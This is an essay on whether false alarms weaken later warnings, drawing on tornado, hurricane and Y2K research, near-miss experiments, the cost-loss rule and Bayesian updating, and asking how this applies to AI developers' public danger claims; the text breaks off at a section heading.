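# Do false alarms weaken later warnings? Evidence from hazard research, applied to AI developers' danger claims

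## Warnings, false alarms and the question for AI

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not then happen at the stated place and time. Weather forecasters, public-health officials and engineers who design alarms have long worried that people who have experienced a false alarm may not act on the next warning. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stop coming when he shouts. They have looked for it in responses to machine alarms and to warnings of hurricanes, tsunamis, tornadoes and disease outbreaks, and their results conflict.

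The same worry now applies to companies that build AI, several of which have warned the public about their own products. A danger claim is a statement by an AI developer, or by its staff, that its own or similar systems could cause serious harm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text, because it feared people would use the program to mass-produce deceptive writing. In 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some danger claims now have a reputation as false alarms. If audiences decide that developers' earlier warnings were false alarms, will they ignore later ones, including any that turn out to be right? There are only a few AI cases to study, and no agreed record of which warnings came true. Hazard researchers have thousands of warnings that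 have been checked against what happened, so their work is the obvious place to look for an answer, though how much of it applies to AI is an open question.

### Four outcomes and three measures

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes how the US National Weather Service scores its tornado warnings. The score in each case depends on whether forecasters issued a warning and whether a tornado touched down. A warning counts as correct only if the tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force. The table below shows the four possible outcomes, with invented numbers for 1,000 storm periods in which a forecaster had to decide whether to warn.

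| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit (25) | False alarm (75) |
| No warning | Miss (10) | All-clear (890) |

Three measures come out of these numbers, and CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the standard definitions:

- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false: 75 / (25 + 75) = 0.75.
- The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of: 25 / (25 + 10) = 0.71.
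- The false alarm rate is the share of tornado-free periods in which forecasters warned anyway: 75 / (75 + 890) = 0.08.

The ratio and the rate have the same numerator, 75 false alarms, but the ratio divides it by the number of warnings and the rate by the number of periods without an event. When an event is rare, these quiet periods far outnumber warnings, so the rate stays small even for a forecaster whose warnings are mostly false. "An 8% false alarm rate" and "a 75% false alarm ratio" describe the same forecaster but leave opposite impressions. The ratio is closer to what the public experiences, since people notice the warnings they receive and have no reason to count the times when no warning came and nothing happened.

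Specialists also confuse the two terms, partly because both are abbreviated FAR. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article by the same researchers, who had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". It also reviews 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007, ten of which departed from the accepted definitions. The same confusion appears on official pages. *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*, from the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, gives a "false alarm rate" of 83.0% for the years before that month. The figure must be the ratio, because a true rate of 83% would mean that the office had warned on five out of every six harmless storms.

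Overall accuracy, the measure most people would use, is worse than either. In the invented example the forecaster is right 915 times out of 1,000, but a colleague who never warned would be right 965 times. The same thing happened to Sergeant John Finley, who in March 1884 began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* lists 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 all-clears. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

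A false alarm ratio means little unless we also know how large an area and how long a period each warning covered. Finley's ratio of 72% is close to the modern American figure, but he forecast for whole regions and for half a day or so at a time, while a present-day warning covers the path of one storm, often for about 30 minutes. It is much easier to be right about a big area and a long period, so the similar ratios don't show that forecasters have made no progress.

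### What the false-alarm hypothesis claims

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued that a false alarm reduces a warning system's credibility, meaning how far an audience believes its statements, and that this loss weakens the response to the next warning. Researchers still test the claim in this form. Breznitz treated the loss as variable, with separate chapters on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm was false.

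Many people who issue warnings assume that false alarms weaken later ones. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie's briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, gives an example from before Hurricane Sandy struck the north-eastern United States in October 2012. The National Weather Service, worried about sceptical residents, added a line to its warning asking anyone who thought the storm over-hyped to err on the side of caution. Drawing on Breznitz, Mackie adds that people who acted on a false alarm can feel that they lost face and were foolish to believe it.

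"False-alarm effect" can mean three things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. People may believe the warner less. They may comply less, meaning they are less likely to take the protective action a warning calls for, such as going down to the basement or leaving the coast. Or they may pay less attention because the warnings are repeated, the way someone who lives by a railway stops hearing the trains. This third effect can occur without false alarms, since people might stop being startled by a weekly siren even if the danger was real every time.

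Belief in a warning and compliance with it often go together, but not always. Someone who doubts a tornado warning may still go to the basement because it is close and the trip takes only a few minutes, while someone who fully believes the warning may stay put for lack of a car or a shelter. People can also keep paying attention to alarms they no longer trust, yet be slower to act on them. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* quotes Becker, a resident of Carnation, a town whose emergency siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake. Becker said another alarm would bring a rush of panic, followed by a wait to find out whether it was real: "Waiting is probably not the right decision, but I just don't trust it anymore."

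A survey that finds undiminished trust in forecasters therefore doesn't establish that people still take shelter, and they may shelter less often for reasons other than lost trust. Trust and action could differ widely when AI developers make danger claims. A legislator might believe that an AI company is sincere and well informed but still vote against the measure it asks for because the measure is expensive.

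### Lying and honest error

Aesop's boy who cried wolf is a poor model for most people who issue warnings. As the National Weather Service office in Birmingham points out, the boy meant to trick the villagers, whereas forecasters base their warnings on scientific evidence. When the villagers found no wolf, they learned that the boy had lied, which is evidence about his character and so bears on any later warning he gives. The absence of a tornado after a warning is at most evidence about the forecaster's skill, and often hardly even that, because a forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a tornado at one in four will see none three times out of four.

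*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a retelling on a web forum, makes the same point with an honest boy. The boy hears something wolf-like and says there is a 5% chance of a wolf. No wolf comes, and the villagers who stayed in bed feel smug. On the third day they ignore the boy and the wolf eats them. The lack of a wolf at first is consistent with his estimate. If the 5% is right each time, it takes fourteen such warnings before a wolf is more likely than not to have appeared. Mackie argues that a quiet outcome no more refutes a properly constructed warning than a house that never burns refutes a fire insurance policy.

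Both comparisons assume that the warner is honest, which real audiences cannot assume so easily. The parable's readers know the boy is honest because they are told so, but the villagers had only his word, and a liar could also have claimed a 5% chance of a wolf. The insurance comparison also suits warnings that state odds, and many do not. Trainor and colleagues describe the American tornado warning as deterministic, meaning that forecasters either issue one or they don't, and official advice is to shelter immediately. The forecaster may mean that a tornado is likely enough to be worth sheltering from, but the public receives the warning without a probability.

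A lie and an honest mistake also fall in the same cell of the two-by-two table, so counting false alarms cannot separate them. Someone who accuses an AI developer of crying wolf may mean that the company knowingly exaggerated or only that it was wrong, and each charge requires different evidence.

### Why most tornado warnings are false alarms

Trainor and colleagues report that 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms over the five years before their 2015 paper. The share has probably fallen a little since then and may now be closer to 70% than 75%, which is still high for warnings meant to get people to take cover. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that the official target is 71% or less and that the agency met it in nine of the last twelve years they examined.

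*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) models a forecaster as reducing all the evidence about a storm to one number and issuing a warning when that number passes a chosen threshold. Storms that will produce a tornado tend to have higher numbers than storms that will not, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Better radar or better science reduces the overlap, whereas moving the threshold only trades missed tornadoes for false alarms, or the reverse.

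Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms a forecaster considers will produce a tornado, a figure they admit is arbitrary. They estimate that the two curves were roughly 1 to 1.35 standard deviations apart in 2008–2011. On their assumption, 1,000 storms would include 100 tornadic ones. At the more favourable distance of 1.35, if forecasters set the threshold low enough to catch 70 of the tornadoes, they also warn on about 184 of the 900 harmless storms, a false alarm ratio of 0.72. If they raise the threshold until they warn on only 80 harmless storms, the ratio falls to 0.61, but they catch only 50 tornadoes. Detection falls by about twice as much as the ratio, the same tradeoff Brooks and Correia calculate for ratios near 0.75.

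After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, official reviews called for fewer false alarms. From 2012 the share of warnings that were false alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters had started to require more evidence before issuing a warning. They found no sign that forecasters had become better or worse at telling which storms would produce tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause but cite the same explanation, and they note that the agency has missed its targets for detection and lead time (the interval between warning and tornado) since 2011.

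Some evidence suggests that forecasters can reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham compared its warnings from before and after April 2011. Its false alarm ratio fell from 83.0% to 58.3%, while detection stayed at 70.6% and the average lead time fell by nine seconds. The office credits research into which storms produce tornadoes, such as the finding that rotating storms in Alabama are more likely to do so when their cloud base is around 2,300 to 2,600 feet above the ground. However, this is only one office, with 94 tornadoes in the later period and 158 in the earlier one, and the national figures show no comparable improvement in those years.

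Forecasters accept a high false-alarm ratio because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A missed tornado can kill people who had no chance to shelter, while a false alarm disrupts part of an afternoon for most households. According to CAWCR, when a miss has serious consequences, it may be right to over-forecast a rare event deliberately and accept many false alarms, as with fog at airports.

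That reasoning holds only if a false alarm does little harm. Brooks and Correia list loss of trust in the warning system among the possible harms, and they knew of no work that had estimated the harm from either kind of error. If false alarms make people much less likely to respond to later warnings, forecasters should set their threshold higher than the lost afternoon alone would justify. The National Weather Service publishes its false alarm ratio every year, but Bewley and colleagues found that it has no data on how the public responds to its warnings, so its own records cannot show how large this effect is.

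## How a quiet outcome comes to be counted as a false alarm

Forecasters count their false alarms, but the people they warn rarely learn the result. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public when a warning was false or explains why, and that the forecasting agency makes no active effort to tell residents its false alarm ratio. Residents decide for themselves whether a warning was a false alarm, based on what they saw and heard and what they already thought of the forecasters.

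Households in a warned area can judge a warning differently from the official verdict. Most tornadoes are at most a few hundred yards wide, so most of these households see no tornado even when the warning is officially counted as correct, and some may conclude that it was wrong. Others may accept an official false alarm as a good warning because a tornado struck the next town. An apparent false alarm is a warning that people treat as a false alarm, whether or not events have shown it to be one. Breznitz's argument about lost credibility is about apparent false alarms, because a forecaster loses credibility only with people who think the warning was wrong.

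### Degrees of error

Suppose a tornado warning expires at 5:00 and a tornado touches down in the warned area at 5:02. The official score is one false alarm, because no tornado came before the warning expired, and one miss, because the tornado came without a warning in force. A forecaster who warned of a harmless storm at lunchtime and overlooked a tornado in the evening gets the same score. But a family who went to the basement at 4:50 and were still there at 5:02 would say the warning had worked.

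Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues proposed a finer scale in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), which they later corrected in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* According to the summary in *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*, by Hannah Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson, they argued that a warning that misses by two minutes should be judged differently from one that misses by two hours, and that scoring both as failures denies forecasters proper credit. The scale has five grades, based on how far the warning was wrong about the event's time, place and intensity. The examples in this table are invented.

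| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Unwarned | A tornado strikes and no warning was in force |
| Under-warned | The warning covers only the first half of the tornado's path |
| Perfectly warned | The tornado comes where, when and as strongly as forecast |
| Over-warned | The warning covers three counties and a weak tornado crosses a corner of one |
| Falsely warned | Nothing like the forecast event occurs |

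All-or-nothing scoring counts a warning as a false alarm whether a tornado struck outside the warned place or time or no tornado occurred at all. Hannah Barnes and colleagues examined 13,593 official tornado false alarms from 2000 to 2004. In 68.4% of them, at least one tornado touched down in the local forecast office's area on the same calendar day, but outside the place or time the warning covered. In the other 31.6%, the office confirmed no tornado in its area that day.

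Two days in the data were extreme. On 15 September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached, the office in Tallahassee, Florida, issued 70 false alarms while 18 tornadoes touched down in its area. On 18 February 2000, the office in Nashville, Tennessee, issued 40 false alarms in about four hours, and the national storm reports listed no tornado, high wind or large hail in the central and eastern parts of the state. All 110 warnings count equally in the official score, though people in the Florida panhandle had far better reason than people in Tennessee to think the forecasters knew what they were doing.

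These figures don't show that two thirds of false alarms were close calls. A forecast office covers many counties, and a tornado at the far end of its area may not be a close call for a family a hundred miles away. The official count of false alarms also includes some warnings that were probably right, since weak or brief tornadoes in the countryside can go unconfirmed.

One difficulty with a graded scale is deciding how many minutes of error are as bad as a mile of error. The scale may still score forecasters more fairly, but it doesn't show how residents decide whether a warning was a false alarm, so researchers have to ask them.

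### What residents call a false alarm

Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010. All lived in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and the sample covered 17 weather events. Interviewers asked each person to describe what a false alarm is and typed the answer word for word. Three coders then sorted the answers into six groups.

| What the respondent described | Share |
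|---|---|
| A justified warning that did not come true | 41.1% |
| A warning that was not justified in the first place | 35.2% |
| No meaningful answer, or "don't know" | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

More than 80% of respondents understood that a false alarm involves a predicted event that does not happen, but they disagreed about whether anyone was at fault. People in the largest group said things like "weathermen aren't perfect", or described a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Among the 35.2% who described an unjustified warning, some thought a storm spotter had made an honest mistake, while one said of the forecasters, "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about".

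About three quarters of the sample brought up whether the warning was justified, although nobody had asked about blame. Many residents seem to already distinguish between an honest error and a groundless alarm, a distinction missing from the official score. When a third of the audience uses "false alarm" to mean a warning that should never have gone out, a forecaster who reports a 70% false alarm ratio may appear to be admitting that most of the warnings were unjustified, rather than that forecasts are uncertain.

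The 6.8% who mentioned tests and malfunctions meant something different by "false alarm". Someone who counts weekly siren tests could report dozens of false alarms a year in a county where forecasters had issued no warnings.

The survey also asked how frequent false alarms were locally, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Of the respondents, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had an official false alarm ratio above 50%. Trainor and colleagues conclude that people perceive far fewer false alarms than there are. They may be right, but the question was about frequency, while the official ratio is the share of warnings that are false. Someone who hears two tornado warnings a year, both false, can fairly say that false alarms are rare, even though the ratio is 100%.

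The timing of the survey probably lowered the ratings too. Interviewers called within a few weeks of severe weather, and at least one tornado had touched down in 14 of the 17 events, so many respondents had just been reminded that tornadoes are real. The response rate was only 11%, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented.

People who trusted their local weather forecasters more tended to rate false alarms as less frequent. Trainor and colleagues grouped the ratings into low, medium and high, and found that each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with about a quarter lower odds of a rating in a higher group. Trust alone explained little of the variation in ratings, about 3%. The official false alarm ratio had a barely detectable correlation with the ratings, which disappeared once the researchers controlled for trust, age and other differences between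 respondents. The official ratio did predict whether people took protective action.

A single survey can't show whether people trust forecasters because they have noticed few false alarms, or notice few because they already trust forecasters and give them the benefit of the doubt. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that the influence probably runs both ways. To the extent that trust comes first, some people see false alarms because they already distrust the warner, which is the reverse of the usual account of the cry-wolf effect.

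### "We were lucky" or "we were safe"

A quiet outcome can also change how people see the danger itself. When a hurricane turns out to sea at the last moment, a coastal family might realize that they were lucky, or they might decide that their house is safe. Researchers call this a near miss, an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. Many official false alarms are also near misses.

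Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested the effect with two experiments based on imaginary storms. ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes the first. About 100 people, some of them MBA students and others with a particular interest in risk, imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group read nothing about earlier storms, another read of a near miss the year before, and a third read of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Those who read of near misses were less likely to buy the insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was as true of experts in risk and natural disasters as of the general public.

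Buying less insurance after three harmless seasons may be reasonable, because someone who knows little about a house could take its survival as a sign that it stands on high ground. That explanation is harder to apply to the second experiment. Dillon and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane and gave them a statistical probability of damage, which varied between versions. People who had read about a near miss were still less willing to leave, although anyone who accepts a stated probability has no reason to adjust it because an earlier storm missed.

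A near miss can make people more complacent or more cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counters this and encourages them to protect themselves. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise, and for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

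How people respond to a near miss seems to depend largely on whether it did visible harm. A hurricane that veers away may leave nothing to see, but when a tree crashes into an empty bedroom, the owner can easily picture what would have happened at night. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who read about a harmless near miss, one with obvious bad consequences, or none at all. The first group were the least likely to protect themselves. Reading about the harmless near miss had also made them more optimistic in general, which helped to explain their choices. Their appetite for risk was the same as the other groups'.

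Dillon argues in the essay *Close encounters* that near misses change how dangerous an event feels to people but barely change their estimate of its likelihood. If so, forecasters who repeat the odds after a quiet outcome may be correcting a belief that hasn't changed. Describing how close the storm came and the damage it would have done addresses the feeling of danger more directly.

Temperament also affects how people interpret a near miss. After the same storm and the same damage, one neighbour can conclude that they are safe and another that they are vulnerable. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses as evidence of safety or of vulnerability. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to an imaginary disaster.

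All these experiments used written scenarios, so participants didn't have to board up windows or sit in traffic. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real near miss. In 2019 forecasters expected Dorian, a hurricane of the strongest category, to strike Florida. Over five days during the threat, interviewers telephoned 871 residents of areas that might flood. Dorian never made landfall in the state, and several months later 255 of the same residents answered a second survey. They were less worried about flooding than they had been during the storm. This fits the experiments but hardly confirms them, since people worry less once a hurricane has gone. Without a measurement from before the storm, we can't tell whether the near miss left residents less worried than they would otherwise have been.

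People can draw the same comfort from a disaster that happened but spared them. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later shocks would do them little harm too, which the researchers called normalization bias. These residents judged the danger by what had happened to their own homes, even though the earthquake had killed dozens of people.

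### When people prevent the harm

Evacuating does not change a hurricane's path, so people can still see whether the forecast was right. Whether some other disasters happen depends on what people do after the warning. In those cases, a quiet outcome may mean that people prevented the harm by acting (averted harm), but it looks the same as a false alarm. The best-known dispute of this kind is about the Year 2000 computer problem.

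Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. During the 1990s, programmers warned that banking, power and transport systems could fail when the date changed. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the faulty code, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated or that the problem had been a hoax.

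The year 2000 computer fault was real. Some programs failed before 2000 because they had to handle later dates. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Other programs failed once the year began. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome before staff discovered the error that May. Some of the systems that were repaired in time had very likely contained faults of this kind too.

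Critics of the Y2K repairs mostly cite places that made few of them, often Italy and Russia. They argue that if the repairs had prevented a general collapse, these places should have suffered one. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries, schools and small businesses that had done little came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the repairs answer that the countries that did little relied less on computers, and that latecomers could use software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere.

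The comparison with unprepared countries is strong evidence against the direst predictions, but much weaker evidence about whether a large bank needed to repair its central records, because no large bank left them unrepaired. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The failures in Michigan and Sheffield show that the faults could do harm, while the critics' better point is that many organisations could have spent less by waiting and fixing minor faults as they appeared. Some of the warnings were probably justified and others exaggerated, but people who remember only that the night was quiet can't tell which were which.

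The more thoroughly people act on a correct warning, the less evidence there is that they needed to. Someone whose warning was wrong can exploit this by claiming that the precautions prevented a disaster that was never coming. To tell the two cases apart, an audience needs evidence beyond the quiet outcome, such as failures in places that took no precautions, or faults that repair crews found before they caused damage.

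### Warnings with no date

People who argued about the Year 2000 problem knew when to look for the failures, but many warnings give no date. Suppose an engineer says that a certain dam could fail. A collapse would confirm the warning, but the engineer wouldn't be proved wrong however long the dam stood. By the definition that forecasters use, the warning can never become a false alarm, because it doesn't say when the failure would have to happen.

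If a warning gives a probability as well as a date, one quiet outcome doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, just as the wolf's absence didn't disprove the honest boy's 5% chance. Only a long series of such warnings can test the engineer's judgment. If the engineer gives each of 100 dams a 20% chance of failing within ten years, and those estimates are accurate, about 20 should fail in that time. Tornado forecasters issue enough warnings to be checked this way, but someone who warns once about something that has never happened before can't be.

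Listeners judge the warning anyway, and each has to supply the deadline that the warner left out. A resident who took the engineer to mean "soon" may decide after two years that it was a false alarm. A neighbour who thinks in decades may consider the question open, and a third may believe that last winter's heavy rain nearly proved the engineer right. The tornado and hurricane research suggests that trust, temperament and personal experience will guide these judgments. This is an extrapolation, since those studies dealt with threats that arrived or passed within days, but it's hard to see what else could guide people when no outcome can correct them.

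Careless or dishonest warners benefit from leaving out the date, because they can answer every critic with "it hasn't happened yet." Honest warners, such as seismologists describing a fault or AI developers describing what a future system could do, may also have no date to offer. But they can still say in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw the warning. If they don't, sceptics and believers can disagree indefinitely about whether the warning was a false alarm or it is too early to judge.

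## How much a false alarm should change belief and action

Suppose a warning did name a date and a place, the date has passed, and everyone agrees that nothing happened. How far should a reasonable listener discount the next warning from the same source? We need an answer to judge whether people who ignore a warning after several false alarms are being foolish or sensible. The answer depends on how likely harm must be before precautions are worth taking, and on how much a false alarm should lower the listener's estimate of that likelihood.

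### The cost-loss rule

Taking precautions has a cost, C, whether or not the harm comes, while doing nothing leads to a loss, L, only if it does. If the probability of harm is p, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L. Precautions are therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C / L. This fraction is called the cost-loss ratio, and meteorologists have reasoned this way about the value of forecasts since the 1920s.

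Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's village in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and a wolf would cause a $600 loss, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings might then be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms, which suggests that they hadn't weighed the cost of responding against the possible loss.

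The lower the ratio, the more false alarms are worth accepting. If a wolf would do the village 100 times as much harm as turning out does, then turning out 100 times to drive off one wolf prevents exactly as much harm as it causes. The villagers should therefore put up with as many as 99 false alarms for each real wolf. This is a long-run proportion, so even after 99 false alarms in a row, they should answer the next warning if they think the chance of a wolf is above 1%, though by then they may have good reason to think it is lower.

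One objection is that the shepherd and his neighbours don't have the same ratio of harm from a false alarm to harm from a missed wolf. The shepherd's might be 1 to 100, because he would lose his flock. The neighbours' might be 1 to 10, because they give up a morning's work to save someone else's sheep. Suppose that one warning in 20 is real. The neighbours don't know this at first, so they turn out, but by the twentieth warning they have a fair idea of the odds and stay at home. At a 5% chance of a wolf, the shepherd is right to keep shouting and the neighbours are right not to come, so nobody answers the twenty-first warning even if it is real.

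The neighbours may have stopped coming even though they fully accept the shepherd's 5% estimate, because answering the warning was never worth their time. To an observer, this looks like the cry-wolf effect. An apology or a better explanation from the shepherd wouldn't bring them back, but paying them for their time might.

The rule simplifies in two ways. It assumes that precautions are fully effective, so if a basement would prevent only half of a tornado's injuries, L should include only that half. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a certain small loss. A family that a flood would ruin could sensibly take precautions at a lower probability than the rule requires, for the same reason people buy insurance.

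### What ten false alarms should do to belief

A false alarm can change a decision under the cost-loss rule only by changing p, the listener's estimate of the chance of harm. Suppose a listener hears a warning from a source she knows nothing about. She thinks the source is equally likely to be informative, with harm following 10% of its warnings, or empty, with harm following none. She therefore puts the chance of harm after the first warning at 5%.

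Suppose the predicted event does not happen. This would be the result for 90% of warnings from an informative source and for all warnings from an empty one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the listener therefore multiplies the odds that the source is informative by 0.9. The odds were 1 to 1 and are now 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. Each further false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9 again. After ten false alarms in total, they are 0.35 to 1, a probability of 26%.

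The table covers this source and a more confident one. For the more confident source, "informative" means that harm follows 80% of its warnings, and each false alarm multiplies the odds that it is informative by 0.2.

| False alarms so far | 10% source: belief that it is informative | 10% source: chance of harm after next warning | 80% source: belief that it is informative | 80% source: chance of harm after next warning |
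|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.7% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 45% | 4.5% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 28% | 2.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 21 | 10% | just under 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

How the listener should act depends on her cost-loss ratio. If it is 0.03, she stops acting on warnings from the 10% source after the ninth false alarm, when the chance of harm drops below 3%. If it is 0.01, she stops after the twenty-first. Two people with the same evidence and the same belief can therefore respond differently to the next warning without either making a mistake.

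The 80% source gains more attention at first but loses it much faster. One failure reduces belief in it as much as about fifteen failures reduce belief in the 10% source. Even so, after its second warning the listener puts the chance of harm at 13%, well above what any warning from the 10% source could justify. After the second failure, the listener assigns a higher chance of harm to the 10% source's warnings, and after the third, neither of the two listeners should act on the 80% source's warnings. A warner who exaggerates can get a stronger response at first but a weaker one later. This may also harm the audience, because if the warner's true record would have been one hit in ten, listeners who test it against a claim of 80% will dismiss a source that was worth hearing.

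Low claims have the opposite drawback. If an empty source claims only 10%, the listener's belief in it is still about 25% after ten failures, and takes 28 failures to drop below 5%. At one warning a year, that is 28 years. A source that claims 1% could fail 292 times before her belief fell that far. To hold such a warner to account, an audience would have to pool the warner's forecasts on many subjects and score them together.

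### The assumptions behind the numbers

The listener's starting belief matters as much as the source's record. A listener who begins 90% sure that the 10% source is informative, and whose cost-loss ratio is 0.03, should keep acting until the twenty-ninth false alarm. One who begins 20% sure shouldn't act on even the first warning, because she puts the chance of harm at 2%. Both can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree about the same source for decades. Trainor and colleagues' finding that people who trust forecasters report fewer false alarms therefore doesn't show that either group is reasoning badly.

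The example also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, meaning that one helps predict the next only through what it reveals about the source. This may be roughly true of ten warnings about ten separate storms, but not of ten warnings in one week about the same cracked dam, which will all be false if the crack is harmless. In the extreme case, the ten warnings amount to a single test, and a listener who counts them as ten failures will lower belief from 50% to 26% when it should fall only to 47%.

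A third assumption is that the hazard doesn't change. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on this kind of mistake, gives the example of claims that an elderly American president had dementia. Earlier claims had been false alarms, and the essay's author admits relaxing because of them. But about 4% of old men develop dementia each year, so after two years without checking there was an 8% chance that the claim had become true. The false alarms were evidence about the accusers, some of whom may have had ulterior motives, but the president was still ageing. Someone who warns too early about a growing danger can raise many false alarms before being right.

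Finally, it is unrealistic to assume that harm never follows an empty source's warnings, because even a worthless warner is sometimes right by luck. Under that assumption, a single hit would prove that the source was informative and raise the listener's belief to 100%. If harm instead followed 1% of the empty source's warnings, ten false alarms would leave belief at 28% rather than 26%, but one hit would no longer prove that the source was informative.

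These calculations set a standard for how people should respond, but don't predict how they will. Psychologists have tested in laboratories whether people meet the standard, and the results only partly match it. Other researchers have built models in which people respond less ideally, and have worked out what a warner should then do.

### Choosing a threshold when people dislike false alarms

Under the simple cost-loss rule, a forecaster should warn whenever the probability of harm exceeds the public's cost-loss ratio. Roulston and Smith ask how this changes if some people ignore warnings, and if more people ignore them when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. Their model uses the cost-loss ratio, how often the forecaster forecasts each probability, and a formula that links compliance to the warning threshold. With a higher threshold, more people comply, but more harm occurs without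 a warning. The best threshold minimizes average cost.

In the simplest version, the forecaster arrives at every probability from 0 to 100% equally often, and the share of people who comply equals t, the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If that threshold is 30%, then 30% of people act on a warning. If precautions cost almost nothing, warnings prevent t × (1 − t²) of all harm, where the first t is compliance and 1 − t² is the share of harm that comes with a warning. Four thresholds show how raising t increases compliance but leaves more harm without a warning.

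| Threshold | Warnings that are false | Harm that comes with a warning | People who comply | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold for issuing a warning is 1 divided by the square root of 3, or about 58%. With full compliance, it would be close to zero. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high if full compliance is assumed, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

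The match between 58% and 60% is weaker support than it seems. Roulston and Smith chose the compliance formula because it was simple, and they acknowledge that nobody understands the real relationship well. The formula also assumes that false alarms reduce compliance sharply, so that only one person in ten complies when 45% of warnings are false.

Their second, more realistic version makes high probabilities rarer than low ones, as they are for severe weather, and adds a number for how strongly people dislike false alarms. When this number is zero, everybody complies. Raising the threshold helps most when people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are fairly common. In that case, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half and, under the formula, roughly doubles compliance, from 40% to 79%.

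Waiting for stronger evidence before warning saves less than 5% when disasters are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, although this is when the worry about crying wolf is most acute. Such a public responds only when harm is almost certain, and the forecaster is almost never that sure. The saving is also small when precautions cost half as much as the loss, since the forecaster would already be using a high threshold.

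### Trust that rises and falls with the record

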